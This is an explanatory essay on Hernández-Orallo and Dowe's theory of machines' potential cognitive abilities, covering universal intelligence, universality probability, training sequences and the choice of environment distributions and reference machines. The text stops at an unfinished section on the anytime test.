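# Hernández-Orallo and Dowe on the potential abilities of machines

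## What does it mean to say that a machine has potential?

A machine's potential abilities are those it lacks now but could acquire through development or training. In *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom* (2013), the computer scientists José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe set out to define such abilities for machines of every sort, focusing mainly on universality and intelligence. Their phrase "machine kingdom", modelled on "animal kingdom", covers every system that could be described as a computing machine, including animals, humans, artificial agents and hybrids. They ask what it means for a machine to be able to gain an ability, how likely it is to do so, and how soon.

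Suppose two chess programs take the same test. One follows rules its programmers wrote, plays strongly, and will play just as strongly in a year. The other starts by moving its pieces almost at random but adjusts itself after every game, and after about a hundred thousand games it would easily beat the first. The test correctly ranks the fixed program higher today, because it measures actual ability, meaning what a system can do at the time of testing. That is enough for someone who wants an opponent this evening, but someone choosing a program to train over the coming year also needs to know how well each could learn to play, which the test doesn't measure.

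Hernández-Orallo and Dowe observe that we usually judge animals, including humans, by what they could become. We don't consider newborns unintelligent for being unable to talk, for example. They note that many animal abilities appear only at a certain stage of development, and that a good or bad environment can speed up or spoil that development. They argue that machines should, in principle, be no different. They use "potential ability" to refer to how quick and how likely the process of attaining the ability is.

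A machine that can acquire an ability quickly is not always more likely to acquire it. A learner that masters chess in a week, but only if its first opponents happen to be good, is faster but less certain to succeed than one that takes a year and succeeds whoever it plays. Both speed and certainty depend on what the learner encounters, so a statement about a machine's potential is incomplete unless it includes an assumption about the machine's surroundings.

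### Older ideas of potential

The vocabulary of potential goes back to Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe cite. Aristotle distinguished potentiality from actuality at more than one level. To use a modern example, a child who has never seen a chessboard could become a chess player. A grown player who is asleep already has the ability to play but isn't using it, while a player in the middle of a game is. In ordinary speech both the child and the sleeper "can" play chess, in different senses. The sleeper's case fits a remark by Hernández-Orallo (2017) in *Cognitive Development and Potential*, a chapter of *The Measure of All Minds*: "Every ability is a potential." To credit someone with an ability is to talk about what they would do if the occasion arose. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's 2013 article is about the child's kind of potential, which is the potential to acquire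 an ability.

Alan Turing applied something like the child's case to computers in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one to simulate an adult mind. This split the problem into a child program and an education process, and Turing proposed using reward and punishment signals for part of the teaching. He did not expect the first child machine to be a good one, so the experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, then try another and see whether it did better or worse. This procedure compares machines by what they can do after teaching rather than when first switched on. It is therefore a comparison of their potential, though Turing offered no scale for measuring it.

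### Agents, machines and complexity

A scale needs a description of learners and their surroundings that fits any system. The one most used in this line of work comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. Legg and Hutter (2007) explain it at length in *Universal Intelligence*. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal, or a person pressing buttons. An environment is whatever the agent acts on. The two take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can. This goal can cover many tasks, since a designer can build an environment that rewards winning a game, solving a puzzle, or almost anything else.

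Legg and Hutter illustrate the set-up with a two-coin game. Before the coins settle, the player guesses how many heads will show (0, 1 or 2) and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess "one", which wins half the rounds, so a program with that single answer built in plays as well as possible. If someone bends the coins so that each lands heads nine times in ten, the same program wins 18 rounds in a hundred on average. A player who keeps count will soon switch to "two" and win about 81 in a hundred.

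Formally, an agent is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next action, given the entire history of actions, observations and rewards. Learning is how the rule's output changes as that history grows, not a separate component.

The machines here are Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes them as simple abstract devices for investigating the extent and limits of computation, and traces them to Turing's work of 1936–7. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. Most Turing machines do one job, but a universal Turing machine can do the job of any other. If its tape holds a coded description of another machine followed by that machine's input, it computes what that machine would have computed. An ordinary laptop is universal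 too, apart from its finite memory.

Potential is hard to define for universal machines. A universal machine does nothing clever without a program, yet for any computable behaviour there is an input that would produce it. In *Cognitive Development and Potential*, Hernández-Orallo asks whether, if we ignore speed, a universal machine could acquire any ability when properly "educated". If it could, then all universal machines could acquire the same abilities, and we would have to compare them by how likely they are to acquire an ability and how quickly.

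The discussion also requires a measure of how complicated an object is. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine produce it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a few lines of code can print a zero in a loop. A record of a trillion fair coin tosses will almost certainly have very high complexity, since no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Choosing a different universal machine changes K by at most a constant, the length of the program that lets one machine simulate the other. No algorithm computes K for every object, so anyone using it in practice has to approximate it.

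### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter begin with an informal definition, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent is π, and its universal intelligence is Υ(π). E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, and μ is one environment in that set. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ over infinitely many steps. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ in bits, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ in the sum.

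Legg and Hutter halve the weight of an environment for every bit in its shortest description, since a bit has two possible states. An environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 11 bits has a weight of 1/2,048. An agent that earned nothing in the 10-bit environment would need full marks in two 11-bit environments to make up for it, or in 1,024 environments of 20 bits. They base the weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want a measure that on average rewards agents for guessing as people do here.

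This weighting favours breadth. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would earn a lot of reward in chess, but chess is a single complex environment with a tiny weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions, takes the most promising action nine times in ten and acts at random otherwise. This learner would lose every game of chess but still have higher universal intelligence than Deep Blue, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

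Universal intelligence may therefore seem to include potential already. Legg and Hutter come close to saying so when they discuss the psychologist Herbert Woodrow's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". They say that whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult depends on the time allowed. Someone who solves a hard problem immediately may only be drawing on experience, and someone who solves it after a very long time may only have had the patience to try a vast number of solutions. They therefore take intelligence to be the ability to learn as quickly as the problem permits.

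In their own example, which of two agents earns more reward depends on the time allowed. One agent soon finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. The other spends 80 cycles exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by about 90 to 36. The totals draw level around cycle 640, and by cycle 1,000 the explorer leads by 936 to 900. To avoid choosing a cut-off, Legg and Hutter cap the total reward that any environment can give. How much an agent loses by learning slowly then depends on how each environment spreads its rewards over time. In one of their environments, the agent earns reward by alternating between two actions, and the reward halves with every cycle, so less than a thousandth of the total is left after the tenth. An agent that needed eleven cycles to discover this pattern would gain almost nothing from it, even if it made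 no further mistakes.

Learning within an environment counts towards Υ, but only as part of a total, which does not show whether an agent started well and stayed at that level or started badly and improved. The agent also enters each environment with an empty history, so Υ does not separately measure how it would perform in a second environment after a long stay in the first. Training changes how an agent responds to new situations, and one could compute a new value of Υ for the trained agent, but the untrained agent's score does not determine that value. Some environments in E consist of a long lesson followed by an examination, so the effects of teaching do contribute to Υ. However, they are mixed with everything else and weighted by how briefly each environment can be described, not by how likely this particular agent is to meet such a teacher. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe want to define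 an agent's prospects, which could differ greatly between two agents with equal universal intelligence today.

### Two senses of "potential intelligence"

Decades earlier, psychologists used the phrase "potential intelligence" to mean the score that a person could reach under better testing. Alvin Mahrer wrote about it in 1958, and in 1972 V. L. Little and K. G. Bailey asked in the title of an article whether it was potential intelligence or "intelligence test potential". Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, warn against confusing this usage with their own, in which potential intelligence is the capacity to become intelligent.

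The same paper illustrates the older sense of potential well, though it uses the example to make a point about test design. Kate Allatt had locked-in syndrome, and those around her assumed that she was in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. Her intelligence had been there throughout, but others had been unable to detect it. Potential in this sense is existing ability that a poor test hides. In the 2013 article, it is ability that does not exist yet, as with a person who has a great capacity to learn but very little schooling, a case that Legg and Hutter raise against ordinary IQ tests. Most such tests are static, examining knowledge and the solving of one-off problems. Better wording or lighting would not reveal knowledge that this person never had the chance to gain. A dynamic test, in which the examiner sets a series of problems and gives feedback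 after each attempt, comes closer to measuring the capacity to learn, because the examiner is partly teaching and can watch the person improve.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe came to the subject through the problem of testing. Their article is listed on the page of the project anYnt (*Anytime Universal Intelligence*), which ran from September 2009 to December 2011 and aimed at an intelligence test for apes, humans and machines that an examiner could stop at any moment. The article followed their technical report *Potential Properties of Turing Machines* (2012). *Universal psychometrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda, 2014) gives the fullest statement of the wider programme to which both belong, and proposes the measurement of cognitive abilities across the whole machine kingdom as a discipline of its own. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe consider it a big challenge to measure the abilities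 machines already have, and they regard finding out the potential ones as both more informative and harder.

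## How do Hernández-Orallo and Dowe define potential ability?

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe define potential ability separately for non-interactive and interactive machines. A non-interactive machine runs on an input it cannot influence. An interactive machine is an agent in an environment, so its actions affect what it receives next. For each kind of machine, they consider a permanent and a temporal potential, which differ in how the acquired property holds over time.

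A definition of potential ability has to specify the starting machine, the property it might gain, the experiences it might have and their probabilities, and how long it has to gain the property. The notation here for these choices is illustrative and is not Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's own, except for one formula from their work on tests.

The division between the two sorts of machine matches a change in how researchers tested machine intelligence. In his talk *Towards Universal Psychometrics*, Hernández-Orallo (2012) describes his earlier C-test, in which subjects had to continue a series of symbols. Their answers had no effect on what came next, so they didn't need to plan or act. He presents Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an extension of that test from sequences to environments.

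### Machines that run on a given input

A non-interactive machine M reads a string of bits and computes an output. Its input can play the part of an education if we split it in two, an earlier part x and a later part y. The machine that exists once M has read x is

M_x(y) = M(xy)

where xy is the string x followed by the string y. M_x is a machine in its own right, so it makes sense to ask whether it has a property that M lacked.

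Consider a machine that copies whatever it reads, unless the input begins with 101, in which case it sorts the list of numbers that follows. If every list has a code beginning with 0, the machine cannot sort a list when it starts, since it only copies it. After reading 101 it can. When a fair coin supplies the input, the machine gains the ability after three bits with probability 1/8. When a teacher who knows about the code supplies the input, the machine gains it after three bits for certain. In general, the chance that M has the property after n bits is

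P(n) = Σ p(x), summed over every string x of n bits for which M_x has the property

where p(x) is the probability that x is what the machine reads first. For a fair coin, p(x) is 2^(−n) for every string of n bits. The number n says how quick the process is and P(n) how likely.

It is fair to say that this machine learns nothing, because it contained the sorting program from the beginning and the input 101 only switched it on. But a definition based only on what a machine does after an input cannot distinguish switching on an existing program from learning. Excluding such cases requires another condition, for example that the input be long or that many different inputs have the same effect.

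Universality, the ability to imitate any other machine, differs from sorting in that a non-interactive machine can lose it while reading but can never gain it. If M_x is universal, then M was already universal, because M can imitate any machine when given x followed by the program that M_x would have needed. Adding x lengthens every program by the same number of bits, which the usual definition of universality allows. Universal machines differ in how likely they are to stay universal.

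Chris Wallace, one of the three pioneers whom Hernández-Orallo and Dowe thank in their article, proposed a measure of exactly this. They cite a 2012 paper on it by Barmpalias and Dowe, and *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (2017) sets out the definition. Bits arrive one after another, as if from a fair coin, and form an endless sequence X. After the first n of them, a universal machine U has become the machine

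σ ↦ U(X↾n ∗ σ)

where X↾n is the first n bits of X, σ is any further input, and ∗ joins the two strings. The universality probability of U is the chance that this machine is universal for every n.

The definition applies to prefix-free machines, in which no complete program is the beginning of a longer one. After such a machine reads a complete program, further input cannot form another, so the machine can no longer imitate anything. Its universality probability is therefore at most the probability that it never halts on random bits. If the machine halts with probability 0.3, its universality probability cannot exceed 0.7.

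The universality probability can be much lower. Let V be a machine that reads one bit and passes the rest of the input to U if that bit is 0, but runs forever without producing anything if it is 1. V is universal, because putting a 0 in front of any program for U makes V do what U would do. But half of all random sequences begin with 1, so V's universality probability is half of U's. Both machines can imitate every other machine at the start, but V is half as likely as U to keep that ability.

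No program can compute the universality probability of such a machine. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* describes these numbers exactly as 1 − Ω^(∅(3)). Here Ω is a halting probability, the chance that a universal machine stops when its program is random, and ∅(3) is an imaginary source of answers the machine can consult. The halting problem is the problem of determining which programs stop. Programs that could consult a source of answers to it would have a halting problem of their own, which would require a second source. ∅(3) is the third source in this series. Even a computer that could solve the ordinary halting problem could not compute how likely U is to remain universal.

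Universality probability measures how likely U is to remain universal, not its potential in Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's sense, since U is universal from the start. It also has no time limit, because U must remain universal after every finite stretch of input.

### Machines that interact with an environment

With a non-interactive machine, one can list the possible inputs and their probabilities without knowing which machine will read them. This does not work for an agent. A robot that never opens doors will not meet the teacher in the next room, and a robot that does open them will, although both live in the same building. The probabilities therefore belong to environments, and the lessons depend on the environment and the agent together. If agent π spends t steps in training environment ν, the probability of a particular history h is

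P(h) = product over k = 1, …, t of π(a_k | h_<k) · ν(o_k, r_k | h_<k, a_k)

Here a_k is the agent's action at step k, o_k and r_k are the observation and reward it then receives, and h_<k is everything that happened before step k. The first factor is the probability that the agent chooses that action given its past, and the second is the probability that the environment responds with that observation and reward.

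A robot that opens the door with probability 0.1 at each step has a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, chance of meeting the teacher within ten steps. A robot that opens it with probability 0.5 has a chance above 99.9%. The two might learn equally well from the teacher and still have different potentials, because the second is more likely to be taught.

The agent that comes out of training is π_h, which is π with h as its past. It plays the same part as M_x did for the non-interactive machine. What remains is to say when π_h has the ability. In their paper on universal tests, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo treat a cognitive ability as a collection of tasks M, with a probability for each task. One of the ways they give for scoring an agent is to weight its result on each task by that probability:

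Υ(π, M, θ, τ) = Σ p(μ) · Υ(π, μ, θ, τ), summed over every task μ in M

Here p(μ) is the probability of task μ, θ is the examiner's choice of timing and resolution, and τ is the length of the test. Alternatively, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe define a difficulty for each task and report results by difficulty. The formula gives the agent's actual ability when applied to π, and its ability after one particular training history when applied to π_h. Potential ability depends on how the scores for π_h vary over all the histories the agent might have.

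There are now two sets of probabilities, one for the tasks in the test and one for the environments in which the agent trains, and the two can differ. For example, a child may grow up in a village and take an exam written in the capital. Changing either the upbringing or the exam could change the result.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also distinguish working time, the time a subject has to respond, from exposition time, the time for which it can see the information. They illustrate exposition time with Ayumu, a chimpanzee who can note the positions of the numerals 1 to 9 after seeing them for 60 milliseconds. Many humans struggle to catch even one in that time. A longer display would raise the humans' scores at once, without any learning. Training time, by contrast, changes the subject and not just the test conditions. Someone who confuses training time with exposition time could mistake slow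 reading for slow learning. Universal intelligence does not help with this distinction because, as Hernández-Orallo points out in his talk, it does not consider the speed of the agent or of the environment.

A machine is either universal or not, but intelligence comes in degrees, so a statement about potential intelligence also needs either a pass mark or an average. With a pass mark c, the chance of having the ability after t steps of training is

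C(t) = Σ w(ν) · Pr(score of π_h ≥ c), summed over every training environment ν

where w(ν) is the probability of the environment and Pr is the probability, over the histories of length t that the agent might have there, that its later score reaches c. The expected score after t steps is

A(t) = Σ w(ν) · S(ν, t), summed over the same environments

where S(ν, t) is the agent's average score after t steps in ν. A(t) gives credit for partial progress and C(t) does not, so the two can rank a pair of machines differently.

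### Permanent and temporal potential

A learner can lose an ability it has gained. Someone who becomes fluent in a language at twenty may be unable to hold a conversation in it at forty, and a program that keeps adjusting itself can overwrite an earlier skill with a later one. The question "could it acquire this ability?" could therefore mean acquiring the ability for good or having it for a while. On the natural reading, permanent potential concerns a property that the machine keeps once it has it, and temporal potential concerns a property that it has for a limited time.

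In the 2012 technical report, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe consider "permanent and transitory potentials", while the same sentence in the article has "temporal" instead of "transitory". The two terms very probably stand for the same concept, since the rest of the sentence is unchanged, including the contrast with "permanent". Although "temporal" strictly means "relating to time" in English, *temporal* is the ordinary Spanish word for "temporary".

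A machine that acquires an ability permanently also has it for a while, so the probability of permanent acquisition cannot exceed the probability of acquiring the ability at all, given the same environments and the same deadline for acquiring it. The two probabilities can be as far apart as 0 and 1. For example, an agent that relearns a skill every morning and loses it every night is certain to acquire the skill but has no chance of keeping it permanently, and whether it passes a test depends only on the time of day.

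How much of this instability an ability can have depends partly on what we mean by "ability". *Cognitive Development and Potential* treats cognitive abilities as stable traits that describe how a subject behaves in general, so it excludes passing emotional states. It also describes the assumption that subjects never change as short-sighted. Something that lasted for a single answer would hardly be an ability, but something that lasted for a year and then faded would be, and a person hiring for a six-month job might not care that it faded later.

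### An illustration with two machines

In this invented example, a machine will train in one of three environments, and a score of 0.8 on a fixed test counts as having the ability. Machine A scores 0.7 now and never changes. Machine B scores only 0.2 now, but training changes it.

| Training environment | Probability | A, at any time | B, before training | B, after training | B, one year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
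| First | 1/2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Second | 1/4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Third | 1/4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A's actual ability today is 0.7 and B's is 0.2. After training, B's expected score is 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.1 = 0.7, the same as A's. But B reaches the pass mark in the first two environments, so its probability of attaining the ability is 0.75, while A's is 0. B is the better choice for a buyer who needs a score of 0.8, and A for one who must avoid a score as low as 0.1.

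The comparison depends heavily on the pass mark, even if neither machine changes. At 0.6, A already has the ability and is certain to keep it, while B still has only a 75% chance of attaining it. At 0.95, neither machine has any chance of attaining it.

B's chance of attaining the ability also depends on training time. Suppose B needs 100 sessions to reach 0.9 in the first environment and 1,000 in the second. With fewer than 100 sessions, it has no chance of attaining the ability. With 500 its chance is 0.5, and with 1,000 or more it is 0.75. These figures show both how quickly B can attain the ability and how likely it is to do so, which a single average time cannot. B never attains the ability in the third environment, so its average time over all three is infinite. The average over the two in which it succeeds, weighted by their probabilities, is 400 sessions, but this omits the 0.25 chance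 of failure.

A year later, B's score in the second environment has fallen back to 0.5. Its chance of attaining the ability was 0.75, but its chance of still having it is 0.5. If the scores don't change after that, its chance of acquiring the ability permanently is also 0.5. B's expected score has dropped to 0.6, below A's.

Finally, the environments might have different probabilities. If these were 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, B's chance of attaining the ability would fall from 0.75 to 0.5 and its expected score after training from 0.7 to 0.5, even though B itself would not have changed. A's figures would stay the same, because no environment changes its score. The table can also be used to compare environments, since the first raises B's score by 0.7 and the third lowers it by 0.1. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe analyse the potential of environments as well as that of machines.

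Saying that B "has potential" doesn't specify any of this. A checkable claim would be that, with the original probabilities, B has a 75% chance of scoring at least 0.8 on this test within 1,000 sessions, and a 50% chance of still doing so a year later.

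## Can every universal machine become intelligent?

In principle it can, on a strict definition of "universal". Dowe and Hernández-Orallo write that every universal Turing machine has training sequences that make it intelligent, and indeed as intelligent as we want, because it can simulate any behaviour. The argument has three steps:

1. A universal machine U can imitate any machine M. Strictly, this means that for each M there is a string τ such that U(τσ) = M(σ) for every input σ.
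2. Let M be a machine that behaves intelligently. It reads the history of an agent's actions, observations and rewards, and prints the next action.
3. Once U has read τ, it chooses the same actions as M. So τ is a training sequence that makes U as intelligent as M.

The phrase "as intelligent as we want" needs some care, because no machine can compute the behaviour of the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. Suppose that agent scores 0.9 and we would settle for 0.89. Rewards are never negative, so after some number of steps N the agent has earned 0.89. If there are finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards, a finite table can list what the agent does after every history shorter than N steps. Some machine M contains that table, and U can imitate M. The argument proves that a correct table exists, but doesn't show how to fill it in.

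A training sequence like this is a finished program that U then runs, so it is hardly an education. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, described something closer to a curriculum, in which a machine works through a series of problems and, after each one, adjusts the probabilities that guide its search, so earlier solutions make later ones easier to find. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe cite his "Training Sequences for Mechanized Induction" (1962) and "Perfect Training Sequences and the Costs of Corruption" (1984).

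For example, suppose the solution to a problem is a 30-bit program. A machine that tries every 30-bit string may have to check 1,073,741,824 candidates. If a teacher can split the problem into three parts, so that the machine can find and store 10 bits at a time, the machine has to check at most 3,072. But this only helps a machine that already searches and stores what it finds, and a bare universal machine needs a program to do either.

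Barmpalias and Dowe (2012), in *Universality Probability of a Prefix-Free Machine*, contrast the strict definition of universality with weak universality, which requires only that U can produce each of M's outputs from some input at most a fixed number of bits longer than the one M needs. They describe a weakly universal machine that produces outputs of even length only when its input begins with 0, and outputs of odd length only when its input begins with 1. The first bit of any training sequence would fix whether all later outputs have even or odd length, so no training sequence could make this machine behave like one that answers some questions with one symbol and others with two.

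### Likelihood and speed

Since every universal machine can reach every level of intelligence, they differ only in how likely each is to get there, and how quickly.

Suppose the shortest training sequence that makes U intelligent is 1,000 bits long, which is 125 bytes, or about two lines of plain text. The probability that random input begins with that sequence is 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301). If someone had restarted U with fresh random bits a billion times a second since the Big Bang, the chance that the sequence had come up at least once would be about 4 × 10^(−275).

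Let W be a machine with the intelligent program built in. If the first bit it reads is 1, it runs that program, and if the first bit is 0, it passes the rest of its input to U. W is also universal, and it becomes intelligent on at least half of all random inputs. U and W can reach the same levels of intelligence, but this simple change makes W far more likely to reach the level of the built-in program.

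Waiting for τ to appear in random input may not be enough. An endless random sequence almost certainly contains every 1,000-bit string somewhere, but τ is guaranteed to work only at the start of the input. Anything U reads beforehand may change what τ does or leave U unable to respond to it.

Speed depends on more than the length of the training sequence. The definition of universality doesn't limit how slowly U may imitate M. If U takes 1,000 steps for each of M's, a chess move that M finds in one second takes U nearly 17 minutes, and U will lose on time to opponents that M would beat. This is why Hernández-Orallo adds the condition "if we ignore speed" when he asks in *Cognitive Development and Potential* whether a universal machine could acquire any ability.

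### Does a universal machine stay universal?

As long as U remains universal, some training sequence can still make it intelligent, whatever it has read so far. Wallace's universality probability is the chance that a machine stays universal through an endless run of random bits, so it is also the chance that the machine always remains teachable in this sense. According to Barmpalias and Dowe, Wallace believed this chance was zero for every machine. His intuition was roughly that anyone who keeps accumulating information will certainly lose universality eventually.

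Barmpalias and Dowe proved him wrong. Every universal machine has a universality probability strictly between 0 and 1, and one can construct universal machines whose probability is arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

To show that it is above 0, they build a machine V that contains many copies of a universal machine, each of which starts to run only after V has read a particular string. For s = 0, 1, 2 and so on, they take every string of s bits that doesn't already lead into a copy, extend it to more than 2s + 2 bits, and put a new copy there. There are at most 2^s such strings, so random input enters one of the new copies with probability below 2^(−s−2). Over all values of s, these probabilities add up to less than 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, so more than half of all random sequences never enter a copy. But V stays universal on them all, because at each point some continuation would still lead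 into a copy.

The result also applies to any other universal machine, because such a machine can imitate V after reading some string. If that string is 10 bits long, the machine's universality probability is at least 1/1,024 of V's. Since V's is more than 1/2, the machine's is more than 1/2,048.

However, V learns poorly. On more than half of all random inputs, it remains universal forever and never computes anything. A machine stops being universal when it halts, so one with a universality probability of 0.99 gives an answer on at most 1% of random inputs. Such a machine will almost certainly remain teachable, but it has almost no chance of learning anything from random input.

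The universality probability is also much harder to compute than the halting probability. Running all programs side by side and adding 2^(−length) whenever one stops gives an estimate that rises toward the halting probability, although nobody can tell how close it is. U stays universal on a sequence only if, after every finite stretch of the sequence, some string makes U match a fixed universal machine on every input. Barmpalias and Dowe describe this condition as having four-quantifier complexity, meaning that it uses four alternating "for every" and "there is" statements, whereas halting needs only one "there is". They prove that even a computer with access to ∅(3), the third source of answers in the series described earlier, could approximate the universality probability only from above and could never compute it exactly.

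Hernández-Orallo and Dowe analyse how potential abilities relate to one another. One relation, which follows from the training-sequence argument, is that a universal machine is potentially intelligent to any degree. The converse is false, because a machine that contains only the finite table described above scores 0.89 but is not universal and could not become universal by reading more input. A machine can even lose its universality by becoming intelligent. If the program built into W is just that table, W becomes intelligent when it reads a 1 and can never be taught anything else.

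### The choice of environments

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe stress that a machine's potential depends on the environment distribution, the probabilities assigned to the environments in which it might develop. Suppose that one environment in a million contains a teacher who knows U's 1,000-bit sequence and sends it first. Without any change to U, its chance of becoming intelligent is then at least one in a million, compared with about 10^(−301) when it receives random bits.

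If we weight environments by 2^(−K), as in universal intelligence, U's chance depends on the length of the shortest program that can describe the lesson. If a 50-bit program prints the 1,000 bits, an environment that sends them has a weight of around 2^(−50), or about 10^(−15). If no program much shorter than 1,000 bits can print them, the weight falls back to around 10^(−301). So this weighting favours machines that can learn from simple, regular environments over those that need an elaborate and specific lesson.

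Hernández-Orallo and Dowe analyse the potential of environments at different levels. An environment's potential depends in turn on which machines enter it. The teacher who knows U's sequence may be useless to a machine that needs a different sequence, so we have to assume a distribution over learners before we can call an environment good for learners in general.

*Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), contrasts two hypotheses about the environments in which learners develop. The "easy paths" hypothesis is that many environments lead learners to general intelligence. The "hard paths" hypothesis is that few do, and that most learners get stuck with narrow skills unless their environment has special features, such as other agents that keep presenting them with new challenges. If the second hypothesis is right, anyone who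 wants to develop intelligence should put as much work into the environment as into the learner.

In *On More Realistic Environment Distributions for Defining, Evaluating and Developing Intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) are also mainly concerned with the presence of other agents. They object that under complexity-based weights, the probability of meeting other agents is almost zero for most choices of the universal machine used to measure complexity. They propose instead the Darwin-Wallace distribution, named after Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace and inspired by biological evolution and artificial life. They admit that it leaves many options open and is uncomputable in many ways. As a practical substitute, they suggest tests in which several agents interact and agents certified at one level of intelligence help to make up the test for the next. This still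 requires some other way to certify the agents at the lowest level.

Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, ran experiments inspired by the same idea. They placed several reinforcement-learning algorithms in cooperative and competitive settings and analysed the effect of including agents of varying intelligence.

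### The choice of reference machine

K can change by a constant depending on the reference machine, the universal machine whose programs we measure. This constant matters a great deal when K sets the weights, because a difference of 20 bits in K changes 2^(−K) by a factor of about a million.

Hibbard (2009), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, shows how much damage this can do. For any chosen environment, he builds a reference machine that produces it from the one-bit program 1. Programs that begin with one to n zeros followed by a 1 never halt, and every other environment needs a program that begins with n + 1 zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have less than 2^(−n).

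Suppose n is 10 and the chosen environment is chess. If Deep Blue earns 0.9 there, its universal intelligence is at least 0.45. The crude learner that Legg and Hutter rank above it earns nothing at chess, so it now scores less than 0.001. The same construction applies to training. If the chosen environment is the one with U's teacher, U's chance of becoming intelligent is at least 1/2.

In 2015 Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter (a co-inventor of the measure) took the objection further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They showed that an agent with the highest possible score under one reference machine can score close to the minimum under another. One of their constructions gives heavy weight to environments in which any departure from a fixed pattern of behaviour permanently ends all reward. An agent that starts with those weights keeps to the pattern as long as it expects some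 reward from doing so. It therefore never finds out that the danger is imaginary, and it would not go to an available teacher if that meant departing from the pattern.

One reply is to allow only simple reference machines, a possibility that Legg and Hutter discuss. Such a machine would be too small to have the game of chess built in. But judging whether a machine is simple requires a language for describing it, and choosing that language raises the same problem.

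Hibbard's own remedy is to base the reference machine on an ordinary programming language with numerical operations. He argues that numbers describe much of the physical world, and that an agent has more ways to recognise similar situations when its observations are numerical. This choice gives more weight to environments that resemble ours. That makes sense for agents that will operate in our world, but it gives up on a measure that is independent of our own environment.

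Giving all environments equal weight would not avoid the problem. Hibbard considers environments that have finitely many states and never return to the same one. If all those with the same number of states have equal weight, every agent gets the same score, because the past doesn't help to predict the future. So training would not improve an agent's score there. Hibbard also questions whether simple environments should count for more. He argues that favouring short programs makes sense when the programs are answers, but here they are questions, and the longer ones are harder.

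None of these replies gives a uniquely correct distribution, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank the whole machine kingdom on one scale. It matters less to someone assessing a particular machine's prospects, who usually knows something about where it will be trained and can estimate the probabilities from that.

### Intelligent or potentially intelligent?

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe briefly discuss whether machines should be designed to be intelligent or potentially intelligent. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) explains that Turing's work contains both starting points. A designer can reach universality from an "organized" machine, as in his 1936 paper, or from an "unorganized" one, as in his work of 1948 and 1950. Reading input alone cannot make a machine universal, so the teacher of an unorganized machine that is not yet universal must change the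 machine itself.

*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015) argues that a learning machine should rest on a Turing-complete model, one that can represent any algorithm. A weaker system cannot represent some patterns efficiently, and so cannot truly learn them. For example, a machine with a fixed number of states can check that brackets match only down to a certain depth and needs more states for each further level, whereas a short program with a counter works at any depth. The paper also notes that, of the many Turing-complete systems, some are much more efficient than Turing machines. Universality is therefore only a minimum requirement, and two designs that meet it could learn at very different speeds.

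If designers know what a machine will face, they can build in the abilities it needs and avoid the risk of a bad education. Otherwise, they have more reason to rely on potential, but must then find an environment that develops it. A machine can be intelligent from the start and still keep its potential. For example, it could run an intelligent program on every input except those that begin with a certain 100-bit password, and pass whatever follows the password to a universal machine. Anyone with the password could then teach it something else.

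Hernández-Orallo returned to the subject in section 12.6 of *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), "The Power of Being Universal". In the chapter summary, he describes humans as universal Turing machines "in a way" and asks whether we too could acquire any ability. He says a positive answer would be comforting, at least in theory. With enough paper and patience, a person could carry out any chess program by hand. But if the program examined a million positions per move and each took the person a minute, a single move would take almost two years. Hernández-Orallo calls cumulative learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills, the "real conundrum of intelligence".

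## Can potential be measured apart from present ability?

In principle, an examiner can measure potential apart from present ability in any machine that can be copied or reset. The examiner trains one copy, leaves another unchanged, and compares their scores. But the comparison is only as reliable as the test, and a test of present ability for arbitrary machines is difficult to build.

### The anytime test

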